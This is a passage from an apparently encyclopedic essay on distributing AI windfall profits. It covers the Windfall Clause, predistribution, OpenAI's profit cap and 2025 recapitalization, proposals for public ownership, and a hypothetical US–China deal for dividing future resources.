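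Bova and colleagues let the clause take effect only if all competitors sign, so that no company is bound alone. They distinguish this *late* clause, chosen once the companies know who is ahead, from an *early* one, chosen before they know. In a race between two companies with e = 0.5 and moderate differences in capability, both would sign an early clause that gave away the entire prize if d was at most about 0.4.

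Companies sign more readily when the race is more dangerous. In that two-company race, the risk of disaster is 23 per cent under the formula. With five companies, the leaders are usually closer together and the risk is 45 per cent. The five would sign even if d were as high as 0.67, so they would pledge the prize to a cause they liked less than a rival's victory. The more likely a race is to end in disaster, the less the prize is worth, so companies lose less by promising it away, and the promise removes more danger. Stronger enmity and smaller differences in capability also make them more willing to sign.

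This helps the case for bundling, because here a promise to share profits makes safety easier to reach. But the pledge has to be very large to make much difference. Under the illustrative brackets, a company with $3 trillion in profits would give away 12 per cent, and in the example a pledge of that size raises safety only from 0.40 to 0.43.

The requirement that every developer sign is also demanding, because a single foreign developer could block the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues saw a promising start in the Chinese company law provision that companies "bear social responsibilities", but it is not enforceable, and none of them is an expert on Chinese law.

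Bova and colleagues also argue that early promises are credible because companies often have more reason to join a late clause than an early one. From this they infer that a company that signed early would not want to leave once it learned who was ahead. Their formulas seem less reassuring. A leader that has pledged the whole prize, with d = 0.4, would do better with no clause whenever its safety would have been above 0.6 anyway, which happens about 72 per cent of the time in the two-company race. A leader far enough ahead to be fully safe without the clause gains nothing from any version of it, and this is the company that people without frontier AI have most reason to worry about.

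The model also assumes that the winner pays automatically. In the 71 per cent example, a company that has already won safely keeps a prize worth 1 if it defaults and 0.71 if it honours its pledge. This commitment problem affects safety as well as money, because if competitors expect the winner to default, the pledge has no effect on the race and safety falls back to 0.4. Bova and colleagues acknowledge the problem but reply that companies have a powerful incentive to find credible ways to commit. The states in Fearon's account of war had that incentive too, and still could not commit.

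### Ways out of the promise

On paper, the contract is hard to escape. The distributor could sue for its money, and American courts usually enforce promises to charities even when the charity gives nothing in return. A shareholder who wanted to stop the payments would normally have to sue within three years of the contract's signing, probably long before any windfall. A Delaware court would also be reluctant to cancel the rights of a distributor that had signed in good faith.

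A company might try to avoid the clause by shifting its profits to a parent or subsidiary, but the contract can cover the whole group. It might sell its AI to a company that hasn't signed, but the sale price would count as profit. It also can't lawfully pay everything out to shareholders first, because dividends have to come from what is left after debts. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that other loopholes probably remain.

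The rising brackets may reward a company for splitting up. If a company earning $3 trillion in profit split into three independent companies earning $1 trillion each, they would owe about $26 billion in total instead of $359 billion, and they could have the same shareholders as before. The contract could require successor companies to add their profits together, but that would be harder to insist on if a competition authority had ordered the split.

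Renegotiation is harder to prevent, since the parties to a contract can always agree to change it. Managers who never made the promise could offer a smaller sum immediately, and a distributor facing years in court against the richest company in the world might take it. Bova and colleagues expect the winner to want a weaker clause. O'Keefe and colleagues would even let an independent body end the payments if it decides that a well-designed global tax has made them unnecessary, and a reluctant company would lobby that body hard.

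Sceptics may say that signing is just public relations, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that publicity is part of the attraction. Signing could please customers and governments and help to recruit scarce researchers. They cite a study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38 per cent lower wages. They also call signing a costly signal of good intentions, but it is hard to see how it can be costly if it is as cheap as they calculate. Another problem is that a company gets the goodwill as soon as it signs, so it has already had much of the benefit by the time it has to pay.

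One precedent cited in "The Windfall Clause" suggests that fear can be a stronger motive than goodwill. Union Minière, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb and worried that the government might nationalise it. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare, worth at least $22 million in 2015 money. The governor refused it because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits. The threat of nationalisation gives a government leverage, and a company that no longer feared any government would not have this reason to offer money.

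A company with windfall profits might be in that position. It could bribe or threaten the people meant to enforce the contract, or win every case. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest making the company pay the distributor's legal fees and give the distributor access to any AI that would give the company an advantage in court. Such access would address the right problem, but the company would have to hand over its best system to the party suing it.

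### Spreading ownership before the windfall

In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution*, Saffron Huang and Sam Manning object that the clause takes effect too late, after one company has gained extreme economic power that it could use to overturn or ignore its promise. They favour *predistribution*, spreading ownership and access before wealth concentrates instead of taxing and transferring it afterwards.

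They also doubt that governments would let a company grow so large. The revenue of the Bell System, the American telephone monopoly, peaked at about 0.4 per cent of world output in the 1970s, and the authorities later broke it up. That precedent is less reassuring now that NVIDIA, which has not been broken up, has revenue of about 0.37 per cent of world output at the pace of its latest quarter.

Under the clause, a company with profits equal to 10 per cent of world output would give away 18 per cent of those profits, not about 1.81 per cent as they write. The 1.81 per cent is the payment as a share of world output, or about $2.3 trillion at today's prices. The clause is therefore ten times as generous as they suggest, but the company would keep all its control over the technology, so their objection about power still holds.

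Their own suggestions include wider share ownership in AI companies, pooled computing power, better support for neglected languages, and tools that help workers do more instead of replacing them. Huang and Manning developed the case in 2025 in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, putting more weight on bargaining power. They argue that if a basic income were introduced after labour markets had collapsed, recipients would have almost no way to keep it adequate. The same payment could count as predistribution if it came early enough for people to invest it in skills or equipment.

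One of their examples is a haulage company that wants to run driverless lorries. It could hand over some of its shares in return for regulatory approval, and some of those shares could go to the drivers it replaced. The timing works because the government asks for the shares while it can still withhold approval.

Predistribution protects leverage better only if people receive something they can use even when the leading companies object. Education may not qualify. Huang and Manning point to the GI Bill of 1944, which paid for American veterans' education and helped create a large middle class. But it worked in an economy where employers needed educated people, and people gain no leverage by withholding a skill that AI can supply more cheaply. Access to a model on a company's servers lasts only as long as the company allows it. Chips that a country owns and houses itself are harder to take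 away, though it will have to keep buying new ones from the same few suppliers.

Shares are more durable, and Huang and Manning argue that people who lose their work to automation could still own AI assets. But new owners may sell too early, as Russians did with their vouchers, and a small holding without votes entitles its owner only to income. Norway, another of their examples, taxes oil at 78 per cent and saves the proceeds in a public fund. It could assert its rights when companies found the oil because they could not move the fields elsewhere, whereas an AI company can build its next data centre in another country.

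Predistribution also costs money now, so companies and governments have more reason to resist it. O'Keefe and colleagues considered a public fund that would buy voting shares in AI companies on behalf of everyone. They found that meaningful stakes would be extremely expensive, and that boards commonly use defences that stop a buyer at 10 or 15 per cent. The Windfall Clause is easier to get because it takes almost nothing from anyone today, but this also means it gives the public no bargaining power before the windfall arrives.

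For anyone who expects courts to keep their authority over the leading companies, that drawback may be acceptable, and the clause is worth having. Anyone who doubts that courts will keep it should want some transfer of control first. A company could do both by giving the distributor voting shares when it signs the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues avoided voting shares because of the legal complications, but without such shares the distributor would have to rely almost entirely on the courts.

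## OpenAI's profit cap, its removal, and proposals for public ownership

In 2019, while its profits were still hypothetical, OpenAI capped what its investors could earn and promised everything above the cap to its nonprofit parent. This promise was much like the Windfall Clause. By the time OpenAI dropped the cap in October 2025, the company was worth about $500 billion.

### The cap of 2019

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level abilities across the board, benefits all of humanity. By 2019 it expected to need billions of dollars for computing power, so it set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money. Each investor and employee would agree in advance to a cap on their return, and the nonprofit would own anything above it (OpenAI, 2019). The cap for first-round investors was 100 times their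 investment, so someone who put in $10 million could get back at most $1 billion.

OpenAI expected that, if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff, in which case nearly all of the money would have gone to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board also controlled the subsidiary. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the subsidiary, and those who did could not vote on payouts where the investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

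The announcement left room to change the cap, which was part of how OpenAI implemented its mission. OpenAI called itself legally and personally committed to the mission, but said that it "may update our implementation as the world changes".

The cap changed, mostly out of public view. A forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, collects what outsiders knew. OpenAI negotiated later caps investor by investor, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2021 that they were down to single digits. In 2023 two publications reported that the cap would rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025, which OpenAI had not acknowledged when the post appeared. At that rate a cap doubles in about four years, and one set at 100 times the original investment would reach 619 times after ten.

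The cap had almost no effect on investors while a hundredfold return was very unlikely. But an investor who bought in at a valuation of $5 billion would have reached that return at $500 billion, ignoring dilution from new shares. OpenAI also wanted far more capital, and in late 2024 it argued that it had to become a more conventional company to get it. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, Altman thought OpenAI would probably also have to sell shares to the public.

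Under OpenAI's December 2024 plan, the nonprofit would have lost control of the business and become a separate charity working on health care, education and science. A group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general to protect the charity's assets. OpenAI replied in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition rested on serious misconceptions about its charitable focus. By then it had given up part of the plan, announcing in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control but that the profit caps would be removed.

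OpenAI completed this *recapitalization*, an exchange of the old claims on the company for new ones, on 28 October 2025. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the terms. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 per cent of the shares, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft had roughly 27 per cent, and other investors and employees, past and present, had the remaining 47 per cent. Shareholders' returns are no longer capped. The business became a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. The foundation also holds a *warrant*, which entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

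### What the nonprofit gave up

A simplified example illustrates the exchange. Suppose investors had put in $10 billion altogether, with all returns capped at 100 times the investment, and the nonprofit owned only the returns above the cap. Suppose also that new shares never dilute the 26 per cent, and ignore the warrant for now. Let P be the total that the company ever pays to its owners, in trillions of dollars.

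Under the cap, the nonprofit gets nothing until P reaches 1, and P − 1 after that. With the stake it gets 0.26P from the start. The two are equal when

P − 1 = 0.26P, so P = 1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35

| Total paid to owners | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | 0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | 0 | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | about $350 billion | about $350 billion |
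| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The stake is better if OpenAI becomes about as large as today's biggest companies, and the cap is much better if it grows far larger than any company before it. If OpenAI will pay out either $500 billion or $10 trillion, the cap has the higher expected value when the chance of $10 trillion is above about 2 per cent.

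The result depends heavily on the real caps, which OpenAI has not published. If they averaged 10 times instead of 100, the break-even point would fall to $135 billion, and the nonprofit would have done better under the cap even at the 2025 valuation. If a cap of 100 times had grown by 20 per cent a year for a decade, the break-even point would be about $8.4 trillion. Outsiders therefore cannot say with confidence whether 26 per cent was a good deal for the nonprofit.

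The warrant was meant to make up for some of the lost upside. A tenfold rise from the 2025 price implies a company worth about $5 trillion, if the number of shares stays the same, so the warrant adds nothing between $1.35 trillion and $5 trillion, where the example's cap was already better for the foundation. To match the cap at $10 trillion, the warrant would have to raise the foundation's holding from 26 to 90 per cent. OpenAI has promised only "significant additional equity". Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting the New York Times on the foundation's first tax filing since the exchange, puts the foundation's equity at $140.2 billion at the end of 2025 and its rights to further shares at $26.8 billion. If those rights are the warrant, as seems likely, it was worth about a fifth as much as the shares.

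### Broken promise or fair exchange?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, argues that the nonprofit had owned most of the future profits of a company worth well over $500 billion and gave them up for a minority stake. Transformer reports that he thinks a fair price would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the shares. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), whose signatories include a former OpenAI employee, is more cautious. It would accept the exchange if the stake and the warrant together were worth as much as the old rights, based on the projections OpenAI had shown its investors, but would otherwise consider it a loss to the public.

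OpenAI's defence is partly about timing. The board's chair, Bret Taylor (2025), wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the foundation now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". This argument has some merit, because shares the foundation already owns are safer than a claim on trillions in future profits, which a company that won the AI race might be powerful enough to refuse to pay. A charity can also do more good with its first $100 billion than with its ninetieth. And if the cap would have kept investors away, OpenAI might have fallen behind and had no profits above the cap to hand over, though it raised a lot of money with the cap in place.

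OpenAI's 2019 profit cap mattered most if AI made one company's owners richer than anyone has ever been. In that case, private shareholders may now keep up to three-quarters of the money. The foundation got something valuable in return for the cap's removal, so "theft" seems too strong a word unless the foundation was badly underpaid. But people who had relied on the cap to protect against an extreme concentration of wealth no longer have that protection.

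The nonprofit's board approved the exchange unanimously after taking independent financial advice, and nearly all its members also became directors of the new corporation. The beneficiaries of the promise to "all of humanity" were not consulted. Such a promise is easy to renegotiate because the people it is meant to benefit take no part in the negotiations.

No court has settled whether OpenAI betrayed its original purpose. Elon Musk, who helped to found OpenAI, sued it for breach of charitable trust. Fortune (2026) reported that in May 2026 a jury in Oakland took two hours to find that he had missed a three-year deadline for suing, and the judge dismissed the claims. The Windfall Clause relies on a similar deadline to protect a company's promise from shareholder lawsuits, but in this case the deadline protected a company that had changed its promise.

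### What two attorneys general could demand

The exchange would probably have gone worse for the nonprofit if OpenAI had started as an ordinary company. The attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, legally represents the beneficiaries of a charity. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies the beneficiaries in this case as "all of humanity". California's attorney general has a duty to protect charitable assets held in the state, even when the charity is incorporated elsewhere. Either official could have gone to court to stop the deal, and investors were waiting for it to close.

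Both attorneys general therefore had leverage, because OpenAI had chosen in 2015 to be a charity. The nonprofit's terms improved while they were reviewing the plan. In January 2025 the press had reported a stake of about $30 billion for the nonprofit, which Not For Private Gain calculates as 9 to 19 per cent of the company. At the October valuation, a stake of that size would have been worth $45 billion to $95 billion, compared with the $130 billion that the foundation got. Former employees and charities were also pressing for better terms, so the improvement was not due to the attorneys general alone.

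The conditions they set are mostly about control and safety:

- The foundation alone appoints the corporation's directors.
- On safety and security issues, those directors may consider only the mission and must ignore the shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that the company's own risk thresholds would allow.
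- The committee's chair may not sit on the corporation's board.

California wrote its conditions into a signed contract, the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). A San Francisco court will hear disputes about the contract, which ends only if both sides agree in writing. The corporation needs the foundation's approval to change its mission or sell its main assets, and the foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control.

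The attorney general gets 21 days' notice of a change but cannot veto it, and would have to persuade a judge to stop it. The contract also leaves the foundation's board free to give up its Class N shares, a special class that gives the foundation control. Not For Private Gain points out that a two-thirds vote of shareholders can remove directors too, though no more than a third of them in any 12 months. Its larger concern is that the same people sit on both boards. Directors who help run the company may not oversee it strictly, and the annual training on divided loyalties that California requires seems a weak remedy.

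Investors may also press for changes. In July 2026, before OpenAI's planned public share sale, a commentary in Fortune (2026) urged the US securities regulator to pause the sale or impose conditions on it until the company disclosed what the nonprofit's control could mean for shareholders. It also criticized the company's articles for not defining the "safety and security decisions" that the nonprofit controls.

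The deal also ended OpenAI's promise to reserve AGI for the nonprofit to govern. Microsoft's licence had excluded AGI, but according to Fortune, the company now has access to OpenAI's models, including AGI, until 2032. The foundation has a say over safety and can choose directors, but it has no other special right to decide what happens to AGI.

California's contract contains much less about distribution. It rests on the assumption that the exchange was financially fair to the nonprofit, but it doesn't mention the 26 per cent or the warrant, and it doesn't require the foundation to give away a set amount. The state's attorney general ably represented the charity's beneficiaries worldwide in these talks, but answers to Californian voters. The contract's first numbered term keeps OpenAI's headquarters in California, which is a reasonable goal for a Californian official but does nothing for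 someone in Bolivia, who is just as much a beneficiary of the charity.

### Slow giving, and the Anthropic founders' pledges

The foundation began 2025 with about $14 million and ended it with assets of $167 billion, which made it the largest charity in the United States. It gave away about $41 million that year, or 0.025 per cent of its year-end assets. Fortune (2026) reported that in March 2026 the foundation pledged to grant $1 billion over the following year. By early December it had approved $1 billion in grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) on the Chinese financial site 金融界.

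One billion dollars is only 0.6 per cent of the foundation's assets, though it is a lot for a charity to spend well in its first year of serious work, and shares in an unlisted company are hard to turn into cash. The foundation has committed $25 billion to curing diseases and making society resilient to AI, but it announced no timetable with the commitment. The attorneys general secured the foundation's wealth but did not ensure its use, so the public has to rely on the board's judgement about when to spend it and on whom.

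Anthropic, OpenAI's main American rival, never capped its investors' returns. Its seven founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, according to Fortune's October 2026 report on the company's filing to sell shares to the public. The pledges are generous, but they cover only the founders' shares, whereas OpenAI's cap applied to every investor. If the founders together held 10 per cent of the company, the pledges would cover 8 per cent of it, and the other shareholders would keep everything they earned.

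Anthropic's seven founders made sure they would keep their voting control even after donating their stock. They own a company that holds a single share carrying 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything except the choice of most directors, which belongs to a separate trust. The recipients of the money will therefore share in the benefits but gain no say in what Anthropic builds. Someone who trusts the founders to be careful with AI may well prefer this arrangement, since the alternative is to give the votes to whoever buys the shares.

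### Proposals to give the public shares

In 2026 American politicians and companies began to discuss whether the public should directly own part of the AI industry. The proposals vary widely in size.

Early in the year, OpenAI published a plan that included a "public wealth fund" to give every citizen a stake in growth from AI, including people who own no investments. The company has suggested donating 1 to 5 per cent of its equity. At the October 2025 valuation, that would be worth $5 billion to $25 billion, or a one-time amount of about $15 to $75 per American. Other companies would have to contribute for such a fund to make a real difference to anyone's life.

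President Trump likes the general idea. In June 2026 he told reporters that he would soon meet AI companies to discuss government stakes. He said there were "concepts where pieces could be given to the American public", according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). He did not say how large the pieces would be, or whether companies would give them voluntarily, sell them or be forced to hand them over.

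Senator Bernie Sanders published a bill on 18 June that would require AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales to pay a one-time tax of 50 per cent in stock. A company that reached the threshold later would owe the tax then, Newsday reports. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them from their AI work, so that the tax applied only to the AI part. Sanders's office values the resulting fund at $7 trillion in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*.

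Each year Congress could spend up to 5 per cent of the fund's average market value on payments to citizens and on education, health care and housing. Sanders estimates the payments would start at about $1,000 a person. Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or just over $1,000 for each of about 340 million Americans. Payments of that size would use nearly all of the allowance, so spending much on education, health care or housing would mean smaller payments.

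The fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends. Because the fund would own half of each company, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion in total for it to receive $350 billion. That is more than twice what NVIDIA currently earns in a year, and Sanders admitted that many of the AI firms are not profitable. The $7 trillion is real wealth only if the companies eventually earn the profits investors expect, most of which haven't arrived.

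This is predistribution, because the public would take its share while the companies still depend on American courts and customers. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, would leave more of the sharing until later. He wrote in June that growth should create the tax base for shared prosperity. He thought that if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains could pay for a basic income, though he also mentioned giving everyone a capital account. A government can adjust a tax once it knows how large the profits are, but it must still be able to collect the tax by then.

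None of the proposals appears to have become law by December 2026. Roll Call described Sanders's bill as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. Sanders said in NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI* that he discussed the bill with Altman for about an hour and that Altman "was not enthusiastic". Sanders also complained to reporters that AI companies can spend heavily against their opponents in elections.

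### When the regulator owns shares

The main safety objection to public ownership is that a government which owns half of the AI industry has a reason to regulate it lightly. If a rule delayed the next generation of models and cut the value of AI companies by 10 per cent, Sanders's fund would lose $700 billion, and the yearly payment would eventually fall by about $100 a person. Voters would notice the smaller cheque without seeing that the rule had prevented an accident.

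Governments already have a version of this conflict, because they tax profits. The American corporate tax rate is 21 per cent, so the Treasury gains about 21 cents when a company earns another dollar of profit. If a public fund was also entitled to half of the after-tax profit, the combined gain would be about 60 cents. The government would bear much of the cost of an AI disaster whether or not it owned shares. Ownership would therefore give it more reason to let companies develop AI quickly, but little more reason to be cautious.

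OpenAI's foundation faces the same problem on a smaller scale. It owns a quarter of OpenAI, and its committee can stop the company from releasing models. If halting a release cut OpenAI's value by 10 per cent, the foundation would lose about $14 billion, more than 300 times what it gave away in 2025. Not For Private Gain warns in particular that the warrant may reward speed when the public needs caution, because it pays only if the share price grows tenfold within a set period.

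Sanders replies that the shares come with votes. He wants the public to be able to "stand up and say no" to developments that would harm it, and he thinks Altman's version lacks this power. According to the American Action Forum, a policy institute critical of the bill, a commission of seven people would vote the shares and choose representatives for each company's board. The president would nominate the commissioners and the Senate would confirm them. Directors can learn about a dangerous project while it is still a plan, whereas a regulator may hear of it only when the company is ready to release it. Directors can also object without waiting for a new law.

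Whether half of the stock would bring that much power depends on how a company assigns voting rights. At OpenAI, the foundation's Class N share appoints the directors. At Anthropic, one share outvotes all the others on most questions. Unless the law overrode such arrangements, the commission could own half of a company and still lack control. Overriding them might also weaken the OpenAI foundation's power to halt a release, one of the few existing outside checks on the company.

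The bill also requires the commissioners to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and those aims will often conflict. The attorneys general handled this better when they ordered OpenAI's directors to ignore shareholders' interests in safety decisions. Congress could put the same rule in the bill and give the safety votes to people who don't set the yearly payment. That would reduce the conflict but not remove it, because the president would still nominate the commissioners and might want larger cheques before an election.

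A smaller public holding would create a smaller conflict of interest. If the public owned 5 per cent of the industry, few politicians would weaken a safety rule to protect the dividends, but 5 per cent of the votes would be too few to block a company's decisions. If the main aim is to share the money with the public, a modest fund without votes, or a tax, looks safer than owning half the industry. Holding half of the votes is worth the risk only if the government is more likely to use them to make companies cautious than to raise revenue, which depends on who is in office.

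All of these funds would also benefit only Americans. OpenAI's plan refers to every citizen, Trump refers to the American public, and Sanders's bill would make payments to Americans. Yet part of the argument for Sanders's bill is that companies trained their models on the writing and art of humanity, and about 96 per cent of humanity lives outside the United States. The OpenAI Foundation is the only one of these bodies whose purpose covers people in other countries, and it can choose how much to spend on them.

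## A US–China deal to divide future resources

The American funds would share AI's gains among people who live under one government, but a bargain between the United States and China would have to address each country's fear that the other will end up with nearly everything. Forethought suggests that the two countries agree on how to divide future resources while neither knows which of them would win. The agreement would work like insurance. A householder can insure against lightning only before it strikes, and a country that already has a decisive strategic advantage has no reason to insure itself against losing.

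### What a guaranteed share is worth

In Forethought's example, each country controls 10 units of resources today. Without a deal, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage and control 10,000 units, while the other falls to 1. Both value resources logarithmically, so every tenfold increase is worth the same to them. On this scale, 1 unit has a value of 0, 100 units a value of 2, and 10,000 units a value of 4.

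If each country has an even chance of winning, racing has an expected value of 2, the same as receiving 100 units for certain. An equal split would give each country 5,000 units, so both should strongly prefer it to racing. Either would rather take even 2 per cent of the total than race.

The terms change as one side pulls ahead. If the stronger side has a probability p of winning, racing is worth 10,000^p units to it. The most it would concede to its rival is therefore

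10,000 − 10,000^p

The value of racing at unequal odds comes from Forethought, and the concessions in the table are this reference's own calculation from it.

| Stronger side's chance of winning | What racing is worth to it | Most it would concede | Least the weaker side would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 9,900 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 3,981 | 6,019 | 2.5 |
| 0.99 | 9,120 | 880 | 1.1 |
| 0.999 | 9,908 | 92 | 1.0 |

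A country with only one chance in ten of winning could still hope for more than half of everything. It loses most of its bargaining position as its chances fall from one in ten to one in a hundred, so this kind of leverage can look strong until shortly before it disappears. The third column is also only an upper limit. At p = 0.9, the stronger side would like to concede 3 units and the weaker side would like to receive 6,000, and the example doesn't determine where between those figures they would settle.

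Both sides would accept an equal split only if neither were too likely to win the race. Racing is worth 5,000 units to the stronger side when p is about 0.92, so a country with a better chance than that would refuse half. Its rival would refuse half if p were below about 0.08. Outside this range, the two could still agree to an unequal split. At p = 0.99, the stronger side would insist on at least 91 per cent.

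Forethought assumes that both governments agree on the odds, which real governments might not. A deal is still possible if they are somewhat overconfident. If each thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of winning, each demands at least 3,981 units, and 10,000 is enough to satisfy both. At 95 per cent, each demands at least 6,310, more than half of the total, so no deal is possible.

The assumption about how countries value resources matters more. Suppose a country values them linearly, so that the ten-thousandth unit is worth as much to it as the first. An even chance of 10,000 units is then worth about as much as the 5,000 it would get from an equal split, so it gains nothing by removing the risk. Two such countries would have no reason to sign. If only the stronger country values resources linearly, it might still insure its rival against losing, but on worse terms for the rival. At p = 0.9,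 it would concede at most 1,000 units instead of 6,019.

Governments that mainly want their own people to be safe and rich are probably closer to the logarithmic case, since nobody needs a thousand times today's wealth as badly as they need today's. A government that wanted to spread its ideology as far as possible might be closer to the linear one. Forethought similarly argues that people with impartial moral aims can always do more good with more resources. So the government that others most want to restrain through a deal may also be the least interested in making one.

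The example leaves out the possibility that the race ends badly for everyone. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that racing leaves both countries with 1 unit, perhaps because someone loses control of an AI system. The stronger country's chance of winning then falls from 90 to 72 per cent, and racing is worth 759 units to it instead of 3,981. It would concede up to 9,241 units for a deal that ended the race. If the two governments had already signed a safety agreement that removed the danger but let the race continue, it would again concede at most 6,019. Fear of a shared disaster therefore gives the weaker side some of its leverage, and deferring the division of resources until the danger was removed would eliminate that leverage before the two sides negotiated shares.

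### How much the two sides lose by waiting

Forethought also argues that both countries should want the earliest possible deal. It defines the surplus from a deal as the total resources minus what racing is worth to each side. The surplus is 9,800 units at even odds, 6,016 when one side has a 90 per cent chance of winning and 879 when it has a 99 per cent chance. The odds may change, but neither side can expect them to move in its favour, because its current estimate would already reflect any shift it expected. A move away from even odds reduces the surplus by more than an equal move towards them increases it. If one side has an 80 per cent chance today, the surplus is 8,409. If that chance is equally likely to be 70 or 90 per cent next year, the expected surplus is 7,685.

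A year's delay would reduce the advantage of a deal over racing by 724 units, but a deal signed next year would still divide all 10,000. If the two sides always share this surplus equally, signing today would give the stronger side 5,789 units and the weaker side 4,211. Waiting a year is worth as much as a certain 6,091 units to the stronger side and a certain 3,759 to the weaker one, for a total of 9,850. Together they lose only about 150 units by waiting, because they face a year of uncertainty about the terms.

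Forethought's conclusion still holds, because both sides would do better if the weaker one offered 6,150 units today than if they waited. But waiting a year would lose them only 1.5 per cent of the total. Two governments that expected to learn a great deal in that time might reasonably accept the loss, as long as they were sure they could sign at the end.

The weaker side has much more reason to hurry. In this example, it loses about a tenth of its expected share even if the talks go ahead next year, and it could lose everything if a sudden breakthrough gives its rival a decisive lead before they happen. The stronger side has some reason to hold out for better terms.

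### Holding the winner to the deal

Any such deal faces the commitment problem, since no court has authority over both countries. In a comment on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, Forethought's summary of the argument, a reader objects that powerful parties have often broken their deals throughout history. Forethought accepts that reputation and ordinary sanctions would not restrain a country that could win everything by cheating, but it is more hopeful than not that some mixture of other methods would work.

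A country can be better off signing the deal even if its partner might cheat. Suppose both countries stop racing when they sign an equal split, and a country whose partner then cheats ends up with 1 unit. Leaving aside what a country could gain by cheating, one with an even chance of winning the race does better to sign if its partner is more than 54 per cent likely to keep its word. A country with an 80 per cent chance of winning would need that likelihood to be above 87 per cent, while its rival would need only 22 per cent. The weaker side therefore has good reason to accept quite unreliable promises, but enforcement has to be good enough to satisfy the stronger side.

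One method is *balanced growth*, in which the two countries would expand at agreed rates and answer small breaches with small penalties, much as trading partners do. This works only if each can see what the other is doing, no single breach is decisive, and both care enough about future cooperation. The Cold War treaties on nuclear arsenals relied on satellites, and later on inspections, to detect breaches. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty also limited defences, so that each side stayed vulnerable and had less to gain from attacking. The equivalent for AI would be for each country to keep a way of disabling the other's most advanced projects. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues developed this idea in 2025 under the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

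Balanced growth sustains a deal by preventing either country from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, so it helps little once one of them has such an advantage. Its main weakness is secrecy, because satellites can't detect a better training method the way they can a missile silo. Forethought warns that a country might secretly assemble what it needs to break away.

Monitoring hardware could help with this, because frontier AI needs large numbers of specialised chips, which come from a few manufacturers and use a lot of electricity. Inspectors could compare the chips in declared data centres with the manufacturers' sales, and a secure component on each chip might record how much computing the chip had done without revealing the model. But counting the chips in each country would miss computing power that the country rents abroad. Monitoring also becomes less informative as programmers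 learn to get the same results from fewer chips.

The two countries could also divide resources in stages, through *staged renegotiation*. A first deal might cover only the resources that either could use within 20 years, and they would negotiate over the rest later. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories did not know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be. Forethought thinks the review provision arguably made the treaty feasible.

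Under this method, the weaker side's share can shrink at every renewal. If the two sign at even odds and share the surplus equally, each gets 5,000 units. If one side's chance of winning has risen to 90 per cent by the first renewal, the other's share falls to about 3,010 units, and at 99 per cent it falls to about 440. Both can foresee this, so they may race to be ahead on the renewal date, and the original deal could collapse before it expires. Antarctica was an easier case because no signatory could use its part of the ice to become stronger before the review, whereas a country could use AI to do so.

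Forethought's more unusual suggestions use AI to enforce the deal. Each government could give AI systems some authority to punish a breach by the other side, even if its own leaders no longer saw any point in doing so. This is modeled on Dead Hand, the Soviet system for launching a nuclear counterattack after the leadership had been killed, though an AI version could match its response to the size of the breach. A government could also give such a system the power to damage its own country if that country broke the deal. In either case, the government would have to let its rival inspect the system, and the rival might not be able to tell what the system would do.

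Automatic retaliation would also conflict with the little the two countries have agreed about AI. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). An automatic threat is credible because no human can call it off, so a government cannot easily keep a person in charge of the response without making the threat less credible.

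An even stronger enforcer would be an impartial military force that the United States and China created together, run by AI systems bound to the terms of the deal. In the past, any force strong enough to enforce such a deal would have been the most valuable thing in the world to capture, but Forethought hopes that the motives of a jointly designed AI could be tamper-proof and easy to verify. Nobody can yet verify an AI system's motives to that standard, and a mistake would leave both countries facing a force that neither could overrule. This kind of enforcement therefore depends on solving much of the safety problem first, which is a problem for an argument in favour of early deals.

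The two countries could instead combine some of their activities, as European Union members merged their trade policy and, in most cases, their currencies, partly to make war between them less likely. Goldstein and Salib (2025), whom Forethought cites, propose that the major powers develop frontier AI jointly. Neither country would then have a separate lead to exploit, although each would still need to stop the other from copying the work and continuing alone.

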